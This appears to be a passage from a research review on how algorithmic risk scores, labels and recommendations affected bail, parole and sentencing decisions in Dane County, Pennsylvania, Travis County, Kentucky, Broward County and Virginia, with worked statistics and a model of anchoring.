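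The printout also contained facts that people in the courtroom might otherwise have missed. The commissioner used it to check whether the person had another case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. The staff who calculated the scores searched several criminal history databases, sometimes more thoroughly than the prosecutor's office had. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the scores, the recommendation and a sometimes more complete criminal history. To isolate the effect of the scores, researchers would have to give the commissioner that history in both groups of cases and the scores in only one.

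### Changes in opposite directions

Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and found that the printout had little overall effect on bail. The commissioner ordered a signature bond in 705 cases in each group, which was 74.8 percent of cases without the printout and 74.4 percent of cases with it.

The tool produced a recommendation in every case, even when the commissioner did not see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the number of decisions of each kind for each recommendation. The table gives the cash bail rates calculated from their counts, with standard errors in parentheses.

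| Tool's recommendation | Cases, printout hidden | Cash bail | Cases, printout shown | Cash bail | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 344 | 43.3% | 335 | 51.6% | +8.3 (3.8) |
| Signature bond | 599 | 14.9% | 613 | 11.4% | −3.4 (1.9) |
| All cases | 943 | 25.2% | 948 | 25.6% | +0.4 (2.0) |

The overall rate hardly moved because the two changes nearly cancel. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and a signature bond in 64 percent, so the average change is roughly

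0.36 × 8.3 − 0.64 × 3.4 ≈ 0.8 points.

The groups also differed slightly in how often the tool recommended cash bail, which brings the observed change down to 0.4 points.

The fall in the second row could be due to chance, but the combined pattern probably is not. Without the printout, cash bail was 28.5 percentage points more common when the tool recommended it than when it did not. With the printout, the gap was 40.2 points, an increase of 11.8 points with a standard error of 4.3.

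If the commissioner had decided the 948 cases with a printout at the same rates as the cases without one, about 28 fewer people would have faced cash bail when the tool recommended it, and about 21 more would have faced it when the tool recommended against it. The printout therefore changed at least 49 decisions, or about 5 percent. Without the printout, his decision would have differed from the tool's recommendation in about 281 of the 948 cases. If the printout never led him to reject a recommendation he would otherwise have matched, it changed his decision in about one in six of those 281 cases.

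The trial's final results support this reading. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers all 30 months and reports modest but statistically significant changes toward the tool's recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, commissioners gave a signature bond to 58 percent when they did not have the printout and 45 percent when they did. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 percent, while higher bail rose only from 23 to 25 percent. This is one score near the top of the scale, chosen as an illustration, so the typical effect is likely to be smaller.

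It is less certain that the printout changed decisions in opposite directions for women and men. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men they classed as risky. In their counts, signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent for women and fell from 74 to 72 percent for men. The difference between these changes is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Almost all of the rise among women was among non-white women, whose rate went from 64 of 81 cases to 67 of 73. The rate for white women stayed at 79 percent. The result depends on about nine decisions in a small subgroup, and chance often produces a difference of that size when researchers compare several groups.

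### Did the printout improve decisions?

A commissioner could follow the tool more closely without deciding any better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the commissioner requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise miss court or commit a new crime, or gives a signature bond to someone who would do neither. But nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

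Random assignment partly solves it. Let *w* be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of them receive one, and the rest face cash bail unnecessarily:

*w* = (signature bond, no trouble) + (unnecessary cash bail)

Researchers can observe only the first term on the right. But *w* should be the same in both groups apart from chance, so any rise in the first term means an equal fall in the second. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the printout changed the rate of unnecessary bail without knowing the rate itself.

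The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes illustrate the calculation:

| Share of all cases | Printout hidden | Printout shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |
| All wrong decisions | unknown | unknown | −1.7 |

The last row is the sum of the changes in the two kinds of mistake, calculated before rounding. Its standard error is about 3.7 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a 0.8-point rise in wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and adjusting for case characteristics, also found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

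This is weak evidence against a small improvement. If the printout changed 5 percent of decisions, and 60 percent of those changes were for the better, the share of wrong decisions would fall by only one percentage point. A simple comparison would need roughly 100,000 cases in each group to detect that reliably. Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule for when to give the commissioner a printout. Their rule would provide one only when the two scores were relatively high and the violence flag was set, and it would also reduce wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

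The accuracy calculation assumes that the printout affected defendants' behavior only through the bail decision, which may not be true. Greiner and colleagues report that the pretrial services office normally followed the tool's recommended level of supervision when a printout was available and used its own judgment when it was not. Supervision could affect whether someone returns to court, so differences in later behavior may partly reflect the supervision level. The commissioner also usually mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, but hearing about it seems less likely to have changed what defendants did.

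In their final results, Danser and colleagues found almost no difference in new arrests or citations, which followed 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent of cases without it. They also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that bail made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

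If that estimate is right, later behavior is a poor test of whether the printout influenced decisions. For example, if the printout changed 5 percent of decisions, and 5 percent of the people affected behaved differently as a result, the overall rate would change by at most 0.25 percentage points, or one case in 400. The commissioner may therefore have paid attention to the scores even though the crime rate did not change.

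Following the PSA in every case would probably have made decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed, without clearly preventing more misconduct. They found the same problem when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model. The commissioner never saw Llama 3's answers, so this comparison does not measure how AI advice would affect a judge. Llama 3 also received only those inputs, without the police account or anything the lawyers said.

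### The limits of studying one commissioner

Greiner and colleagues report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. At least one other commissioner, Brian Asmus, also used the tool. Associated Press (2019) describes a hearing in which Asmus considered a man with a missed court date and three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them for assaulting his fiancée. Asmus called it a "close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA. A score seems most likely to matter in a close case like this, but we can't tell from one hearing what he would have done without it.

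More cases make the estimate of Hanson's response more precise, but they reveal little about how other judges would respond. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true effect across judges, *J* the number of judges, and *s* the standard error from the limited number of cases. If each judge hears an equal share of the cases, the standard error for the average judge is approximately

√(*τ*²/*J* + *s*²).

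Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, but Hanson was the only judge in the study. If the effect varied across judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for the average effect across judges would be 5.4 points. Dividing the same number of cases among ten judges would reduce it to 2.5. The trial is therefore good evidence that the printout influenced Hanson, but it cannot establish that the printout would influence the typical judge.

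Hanson also had an unusually high opinion of the tool. He told the researchers that it was the best one he had and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes. A judge who disliked it might have responded less. But Hanson doubted that the recommendations were based on evidence and paid more attention to the scores for missing court and committing new crimes, so a judge who trusted the recommendations might have followed them more often.

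Hanson's experience with the PSA may also have reduced the measured effect, since what he learned from it may have influenced his decisions in cases where the score was hidden. He said that as he became more familiar with the tool, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. The county had begun using it in April 2017, a month before random assignment started, so he had some practice from the outset.

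Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers by checking whether decisions depended on how many printouts the commissioner had received on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this (*p* = 0.71), but the test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It also could not detect what Hanson described, because knowledge built up over months does not depend on the number of printouts he saw the day before. Comparing the early and late months of the trial would be more informative, because if he was learning, his decisions in hidden-score cases should have followed the scores more closely over time.

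Dane County can no longer run the comparison with new cases. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody starting January 3, 2020, more than seven months before the interim report appeared.

### Parole decisions without a forecast

Pennsylvania's parole board decides whether to release people from prison before their sentences end, so its members can weigh a prison record as well as the original offense. By spring 2013, they were receiving forecasts of re-offending before parole interviews. Berk (2022), in *Projecting Violent Re-Offending in a Parole Population*, says the forecasts came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

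Berk compared inmates whose forecasts reached the parole board in time for its decision in 2012 with inmates whose forecasts came too late. The delays were close to random, but not completely, because staff prioritized violent cases.

This priority could distort a simple comparison of release rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 55 percent of inmates with forecasts and 35 percent of those without were flagged for violent offenses. If the board released 50 percent of flagged inmates and 65 percent of the others, whether or not it saw a forecast, about 57 percent of inmates with forecasts and 60 percent of those without would be released. The forecasts would appear to have reduced releases by three percentage points even though they had no effect. By the same arithmetic, the two groups could have equal release rates even if the forecasts had increased releases by three points.

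Berk's separate analyses of flagged and unflagged inmates remove this problem only if delays were random within each group, and they may not have been. Incomplete records, for example, might have both delayed an inmate's forecast and made the board more reluctant to grant release. The design is therefore weaker than random assignment, but stronger than a comparison in which board members chose when to consult a forecast.

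As in Dane County, who was released seems to have changed even though the overall rate stayed stable, but the reason may be different. Bail decisions in Dane County were largely independent of each other, and the increases and decreases happened to be similar in size. A parole board may have a customary release rate or feel pressure from the number of available prison places. If so, it might use forecasts to choose whom to release while keeping the total roughly constant, and researchers could learn almost nothing from the overall rate about how much the forecasts mattered. It is uncertain whether Pennsylvania's board worked this way.

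The conclusion is further limited because the delays occurred while the forecasts were new, so the comparison measures the board's early response rather than its settled practice. Berk also helped develop the forecasts he evaluated, which gave him a professional interest in finding them useful. However, his finding of no effect on the total release rate does not obviously serve that interest.

### An overnight change in Travis County

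Travis County, which includes Austin, introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) uses court and jail records to compare defendants booked shortly before and after the change. This is a regression discontinuity with a date as the cutoff instead of a score.

The policy increased the use of nonfinancial bonds, which let people leave jail without paying, by 6.5 percent and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 percent. These are relative changes, so they are smaller in percentage points. For example, if half of defendants had previously received a nonfinancial bond, a 6.5 percent increase would be about three percentage points. Neither effect lasted beyond two months.

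As with any first rollout, other changes made at the same time could have caused the jump. Judges may have received training on the new policy, or may have become more lenient because they knew the county wanted to detain fewer people. The study measures the effect of the whole policy, and the score may account for only part of that effect.

There is also stronger evidence for the initial jump than for the later fade. Researchers can estimate the jump by comparing people booked shortly before and after the date. To say that the effect had disappeared two months later, they need to estimate what bond decisions would have been by then without the policy, which depends on how seasons, arrests and court practices were changing. A control group that continued to receive no scores would have shown this directly.

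If the fade in Travis County is real, a return to the earlier rates would mean that the policy had stopped changing overall decisions, perhaps because judges lost interest in the scores or saw some of the people they had released arrested again. A shrinking effect in Dane County would be harder to interpret, because the difference between groups could shrink if the commissioner applied what he had learned to cases without a printout. That could not happen in Travis County, which had no cases with hidden scores after the change.

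Even if overall release rates returned to normal, judges might still be using the scores. They might be releasing more low-risk people and detaining more high-risk ones, as the Dane County commissioner did. To find out, researchers would need to calculate scores for defendants booked before the policy and check whether the difference in release rates between low-risk and high-risk defendants was still larger than it had been then.

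### How the effects compare

The studies measure different decisions, so their estimates can't be compared directly. In Dane County, the printout changed the bail type in at least 5 percent of cases, with a larger effect among people with a high score for new crime. In Travis County, overall rates changed by perhaps a few percentage points and then returned to normal. In Pennsylvania, the scores mainly changed who was released. These results are broadly similar to those of the child protection trials, where access to a score had little effect on the total number of investigations but may have changed which families received attention.

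Averages are especially misleading when a tool favors harsher treatment for some people and milder treatment for others. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that using scores in Virginia sentencing led to longer sentences for high-scoring defendants and shorter ones for low-scoring defendants. An unchanged average can hide such changes, but it would also occur if nobody read the scores. The Dane County researchers could tell these two situations apart because they knew the recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner had not seen it.

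Scores might also have modest effects because of how judges use them. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. A judge might, for example, cite a low score to justify a release she had already decided on, so that the score appeared in the court record without having changed the decision. Counting how often judges mention a score may therefore not show how much it influences them, which makes comparisons with decisions made when scores were hidden more valuable. Interviews alone cannot establish how many decisions would have been different without the scores.

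Dane County still seems to provide the best randomized evidence from real court hearings. Trials involving more judges would help show whether Hanson's response was typical. The Access to Justice Lab also agreed to evaluate the PSA in Polk and Linn Counties, Iowa, which both adopted it in 2018. The lab planned to randomize cases for two years and follow them for another two. Danser and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the lab was checking whether its explanations for the Dane County results also held at its other trial sites, and would report the combined results later.

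## Is it the score or the label and recommendation attached to it that moves judges?

The score judges receive usually comes with a label such as "high risk", and often with a recommended decision, as it did on the Dane County printout. Studies in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges treated people with nearly identical scores differently when the label or recommendation differed. In Kentucky, a recommendation against money bail seems to have made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely not to require it in borderline cases, separately from any effect of the information about risk. The reason for this effect is less clear.

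### Where the lines come from

A label covers a range of scores with one word, and a recommendation names a decision. Someone has to choose the cutoffs for both, because the scores don't determine them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives an example from Kentucky, whose tool scored defendants from 0 to 24. Before the state made recommendations, judges required no money bail in about 32 percent of cases. Recommending no money bail for scores below 4 would have matched this practice. The state instead recommended it for scores below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases.

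When an agency introduces a score, a label and a recommendation together, comparing decisions before and after measures only their combined effect. Researchers can separate their effects if the recommendation came later than the score, or if they can compare people just above and just below a score cutoff, and both approaches are possible in Kentucky.

### What Kentucky's judges heard

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews each person booked into jail and telephones a judge within 24 hours. The officer describes the charges and the alleged incident, and the judge decides on bail in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

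From March 2011, officers scored defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Officers converted the total into a level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and told the judge the level but not the points.

At first, officers could leave the level out of the call. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required them to include it. The law also recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. This was much easier than getting a supervisor's approval, which Allegheny County required for overriding its mandatory flag.

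Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effect of the law as a whole. She found that it substantially changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial. The two results are compatible because many people pay their bail. If 15 in every 100 defendants no longer had to post money, but 10 of them would have paid it, bail decisions would change by 15 percentage points and releases by only 5. The changes also faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

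Albright used the same law to study the recommendation alone. She first used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases decided without money bail started at 31 percent and rose about 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk cases, which barely changed.

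The comparison has two weaknesses. Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable data from before the law, too little to establish that the two groups had been following parallel trends. The law also made other changes, including requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This could have altered the mix of people in jail, so Albright excluded those offenses.

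### Separating the recommendation from the label

Some judges may not have been hearing the risk level in the phone call before the law made it compulsory, so the 15-point rise could partly reflect the effect of hearing it for the first time. To exclude that effect, Albright compared cases on either side of the lines between levels. The table shows how many percentage points more often judges required no money bail just below each line than just above it.

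| Line between levels | Does the recommendation differ across the line? | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | No | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Only after the law | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The gap of 12.7 points at the upper line has three possible sources. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The third source, *F*, is a difference between the defendants themselves. About 60 percent of people with 14 points had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 40 percent of those with 13. If judges heard the level in a share *ω* of calls before the law and in all calls after it, then

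gap before = *ωL* + *F*

gap after = *L* + *F* + *R*

increase = *R* + (1 − *ω*)*L*

The difference in felony convictions was the same in both periods, so it cancels out. The increase of 6.2 points equals the effect of the recommendation only if judges had always heard the level (*ω* = 1). Otherwise, the increase is larger than that effect.

Albright used the lower line to estimate *ω*, the share of calls before the law in which judges heard the level. The recommendation there was the same on both sides, so the gap should reflect only the label, and the gap before the law should equal *ω* times the gap after it. The gaps were 7.9 and 9.9 percentage points, so *ω* is 0.80. The effect of the recommendation is therefore 6.2 − 0.20*L*. The gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law limits *L* to at most 8.1, which puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges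 required no money bail for 16 percent of people who scored 14, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

This range treats the estimated gaps as exact, although the early ones rest on less than three months of cases. The lower limit is sensitive to *ω*. In general it equals

6.2 − 6.5 × (1 − *ω*)/*ω*

If judges had heard the level in 60 percent of calls before the law, the lower limit would be 1.9 points, and if they had heard it in 50 percent, the limit would be about zero. The conclusion therefore depends on judges having heard the level in most calls before June 2011. An earlier version by Albright (2024) estimated the effect in borderline cases at 50 percent, so the estimate has fallen with further analysis.

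Albright ran a different check on people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero. They had no criminal record, so hearing "low risk" should have told the judge almost nothing new. The share of decisions without money bail still rose from a baseline of 66 percent, by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. This is good evidence that something other than the risk level mattered. It does not completely isolate the effect of the recommendation, since judges may have become more lenient in minor cases because they knew the legislature wanted fewer people in jail.

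A bigger change occurred in immigration detention. Albright cites a 2024 working paper by David Hausman, who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so ending the recommendations may explain only part of the fall.

### Protection from blame

Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency less risky for judges. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. If the recommendation was to release, the judge can share the blame for a release that goes wrong with the legislature.

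In her model, a judge weighs the expected cost of each choice. Let *p*ₘ be the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if no money is required, and *c*ₘ the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *p*_d be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *c*_d the cost to the judge of that detention. The judge requires no money if

*p*ₘ*c*ₘ < *p*_d*c*_d

If *p*_d is 0.5, *c*_d is 2 and *c*ₘ is 10, the right side equals 1, and the judge sets no money bail for defendants whose risk is below 10 percent. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad outcome, *c*ₘ falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk is now released without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

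If a recommendation only conveyed information about risk, it should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Albright therefore interprets the increase in leniency as support for the blame explanation.

Some other evidence suggests that officials think this way. Stevenson and Doleac interviewed judges in Virginia, many of whom said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have. Albright describes a Milwaukee case in which the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A tool can therefore increase the blame officials face as well as reduce it, since an official who is more lenient than the tool suggests is easier to criticize than one who never had a tool.

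Elections provide a partial test of whether judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, because blame can hurt them more when they are about to face voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterward, and how often defendants got into trouble changed little. This is what one would expect if judges were avoiding blame, but they might also detain more high-risk defendants before an election without any recommendation, to look tough. One could test for this by comparing defendants on either side of the recommendation's cutoff and checking whether the gap in their detention rates widens as the election approaches.

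The Kentucky data do not measure blame directly, and other motives could have produced the same increase. Rejecting the recommendation took a little effort, and a judge with a few minutes for each call may have preferred the default. Judges may also have felt bound to respect a policy the legislature had written into law. In another version of her abstract, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in the cost of certain decisions. That description fits the evidence better because it covers effort and duty as well as blame.

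### A label as information

Even before the law, Kentucky's judges were noticeably more lenient with people who had 13 points than with people who had 14, though the two groups pose nearly the same risk. Such gaps at the lines between levels don't necessarily show that judges overreact to words. The judges were told only the level, not the points, and the average "high" case is riskier than the average "moderate" one.

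Suppose that 15 percent of moderate-risk defendants and 30 percent of high-risk ones get into trouble, but that the rate is 22 percent for people with 13 points, who are labeled moderate, and 23 percent for people with 14, who are labeled high. A judge who hears only the label should estimate the risk at 15 or 30 percent, adjusted for whatever else the officer has said, and will then treat two similar people very differently. A researcher who can see the points will notice the inconsistency, but the judge has used the available information reasonably, and the fault lies in the decision to withhold the points.

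This argument also weakens Albright's case against the informational explanation of recommendations. She assumes that judges can learn from a recommendation only that the risk level is low or moderate, which they already know. But the levels are relative, as she notes, so a judge who sees "moderate" does not know whether 5 percent or 40 percent of such defendants will miss court. A judge who had assumed a high rate might take the legislature's recommendation as a sign that the true rate was low enough for release. That judge would become more lenient because their belief about risk had changed, without any change in the consequences of a mistake.

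The misdemeanor cases with zero points are some evidence against this reading, because judges presumably knew roughly how such people behave. But judges had been requiring money from a third of them, so perhaps they overestimated the risk even in these cases. An experiment could help settle this by telling some judges the actual rate of misconduct at each level. If a recommendation matters mainly as information about risk, it should affect those judges much less than the others.

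By Albright's estimates, the label may have mattered as much as the recommendation. After the law, the gap between low and moderate risk, where only the label differed, was 9.9 points. The recommendation added 4.6 to 6.2 points at the other cutoff. The two figures describe different defendants, so they do not show that labels generally have a stronger effect, but they suggest that an agency can influence judges considerably without recommending anything.

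### Risk labels in Broward County

Courts in Broward County, Florida, received scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, Cowgill (2018) compared defendants there whose underlying risk fell just on either side of a cutoff between labels. According to Albright, the study showed that a change in the label had a causal effect on criminal proceedings.

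This design separates the label from the defendant's actual risk, but less completely from the displayed number. When the label changes from low to medium, the score also rises from 4 to 5, so a judge who sees both could be reacting to either. The step from 5 to 6 is a useful comparison because the number also rises by one but the label stays the same. If decisions change much more between 4 and 5 than between 5 and 6, the label is the more likely cause.

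The informational argument is also weaker when judges can see the number, because a judge who knows that a defendant scored 5 learns nothing more about the defendant's rank from the word "medium". But few judges know how often people who score 5 reoffend, and some may take the word as expert advice on how seriously to treat the score.

Another Broward study, *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, uses more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. This comparison is better for measuring the effect of the tool as a whole, since it includes people whose scores are far from the cutoffs between labels. It cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the scores, because the county introduced both at the same time.

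### Virginia's diversion cutoff

Virginia's legislature voted in 1994 to abolish parole, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state adopted risk assessment at sentencing to offset the cost by locking up fewer nonviolent offenders. From the early 2000s, sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

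In the 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in their *Online Appendix* that sentences were 1.75 months shorter below the cutoff, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The standard error is 0.81 months, so the true difference could be anywhere from a few days to more than three months.

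A difference this large is hard to justify by the information in the score. When comparing a person who was later convicted of a new felony with one who was not, the tool ranked the first as riskier only 58 percent of the time, while guessing would achieve 50 percent. A more sophisticated model that Stevenson and Doleac built from more data reached 59 percent. The true difference in risk between offenders labeled low-risk and the rest was therefore probably modest, and at the cutoff it was close to zero. But judges may not have known how little the score could predict, and if so, they might have taken the low-risk label more seriously than it deserved.

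Even so, fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion received it. Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to aims the score did not reflect, above all leniency toward the young. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less culpable.

The records show that judges held to this aim, giving young defendants sentences about 25 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk score. Among defendants with the same score, guidelines sentence and judge, the difference was still about 23 percent. In that same comparison, women received sentences about 12 percent shorter than men, and Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants.

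Adopting the tool worsened outcomes for young defendants, but far less than if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac compared the actual changes with a simulation of full compliance. The table shows how much outcomes worsened for young defendants relative to older ones.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
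| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges therefore made roughly a quarter of the change that the recommendations called for. This also limited how much the tool could improve public safety, since age is one of the best predictors of new crimes. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In their 2024 article, they describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as systematic, which suggests that judges had other objectives besides preventing crime. Someone who thought preventing crime was the only purpose of a sentence would see many of these departures as errors.

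Departures from the algorithm's recommendation are harder to defend at bail hearings, where risk is the main consideration. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random. But the study's measure of a good decision would also count against a judge who spared a young defendant detention on principle.

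*Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of the Virginia tool varied widely and that they disagreed about risk assessment. The 23 percent difference at the cutoff is an average, so it may combine judges who usually followed the recommendation with others who ignored it.

### Away from the cutoff

A cutoff study estimates effects only for people near the line, but Albright's difference-in-differences method estimates them at every score from 0 to 13 in Kentucky. The share of cases without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at each score. It rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent at a score of 13, and by 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent at a score of 0. The relative increase was therefore larger near the line, but the law changed more decisions per hundred among people with no risk factors.

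These estimates need stronger assumptions than the comparison at the line. People with no criminal record have little in common with the high-risk defendants who serve as their control group, so parallel trends are less likely. The estimates also include the effect of making the risk level compulsory. Researchers often have to choose between a more reliable estimate for a narrow group and a less reliable one for everybody.

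A gap in sentences at a cutoff also doesn't show whether the tool made punishment harsher above the cutoff or milder below it. Suppose that offenders just above the cutoff receive sentences a third longer than those just below it, and that everyone near it would have received 60 months without the tool. The tool could have raised sentences above the cutoff to 80 months or lowered those below it to 45.

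The gap in sentences at a cutoff can be misleading about a tool's overall effect, as Virginia's separate assessment for sex offenders shows. The state designed it to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders by raising the upper end of the recommended range for those above certain scores. It did not recommend shorter sentences for anyone. Offenders just above the cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared sex offenders with defendants whom the policy did not affect, they found that incarceration rates and average sentences for sex offenders had fallen after the state introduced the tool. Judges had apparently reduced sentences for people with low scores by more than they increased them for people with high scores.

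Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient with a group that the public fears. They also consider whether judges had learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but find this less convincing because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates. If political cover is the explanation, the absence of a high-risk label protected judges from blame without any recommendation of leniency.

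Cutoff studies also show little about whether judges use the number itself. In Virginia, the relationship between a nonviolent offender's estimated score and the length of the sentence became about 24 percent steeper after the tool arrived, with a margin of error from about 5 to 43 percent. Judges might have been responding to the whole range of scores, but the diversion recommendation alone could have produced the same result, because it shortened sentences only for people with low scores. An analyst could test this by measuring the relationship separately for people above and below the cutoff. Everyone within each group has the same recommendation, so if the relationship became steeper there too, judges were probably responding to the number.

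## Does a displayed number anchor the decision or only inform it?

A risk score carries information, so an official who changes a decision after seeing one may be reasoning well. Anchoring is the mistake of giving the number more weight than its information deserves. In laboratory experiments, meaningless numbers have raised and lowered the sentences experienced judges chose. Field studies of risk scores usually can't test for this effect, because agencies record what officials decided but not how likely they thought a bad outcome was. The closest observations of real screening meetings come from Douglas County, where teams saw the score last and rarely changed their minds.

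### How much weight does a score deserve?

Suppose a screener thinks a child has a 20 percent chance of removal from home, and the tool then displays 50 percent. Her final estimate is a weighted average of the two:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × score

If *w* is 0 she ignores the score, and if it is 1 she adopts it. When her errors and the tool's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

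best *w* = *s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

where *s*₁ is the standard deviation of her own errors and *s*₂ that of the tool's. The less reliable she is, the more weight the score deserves. If her errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the tool's have one of 20, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and her answer should be 26 percent. An answer of 38 percent would imply a weight of (38 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.6, which is anchoring.

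| Weight on the score | Final estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.0 points |
| 0.2 (best) | 26% | 8.9 points |
| 0.4 | 32% | 10.0 points |
| 0.6 | 38% | 12.6 points |
| 1 | 50% | 20.0 points |

A screener who gives the score a weight of 0.4, twice the best weight of 0.2, is exactly as accurate as one who never sees it. Between 0.2 and 0.4, she is anchoring but still more accurate than she would be without the score. Above 0.4, she would be more accurate without it. Evidence of anchoring is therefore not enough to show that a tool does harm.

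If the standard deviations were reversed, making the screener less accurate than the tool, the best weight on the score would be 0.8 and the best answer 44 percent. Her answer of 38 percent would then give the score too little weight. An analyst therefore can't identify anchoring from the size of someone's response to a score without also knowing how accurate the person and the tool are.

Shared records complicate the test further. The screener and the tool both look at the family's history, so a misleading entry, such as an old report that came from a hostile neighbor, can push both estimates too high. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

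best *w* = (*s*₁² − *r**s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r**s*₁*s*₂)

In the original example, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the best weight on the score from 0.2 to 0.125, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to zero. In that last case, a screener who had already read the history would be counting it twice if she moved toward the score at all. But when the tool is more accurate than the screener, the overlap raises the best weight on the score. With the standard deviations reversed, a correlation of 0.25 raises it from 0.8 to 0.875.

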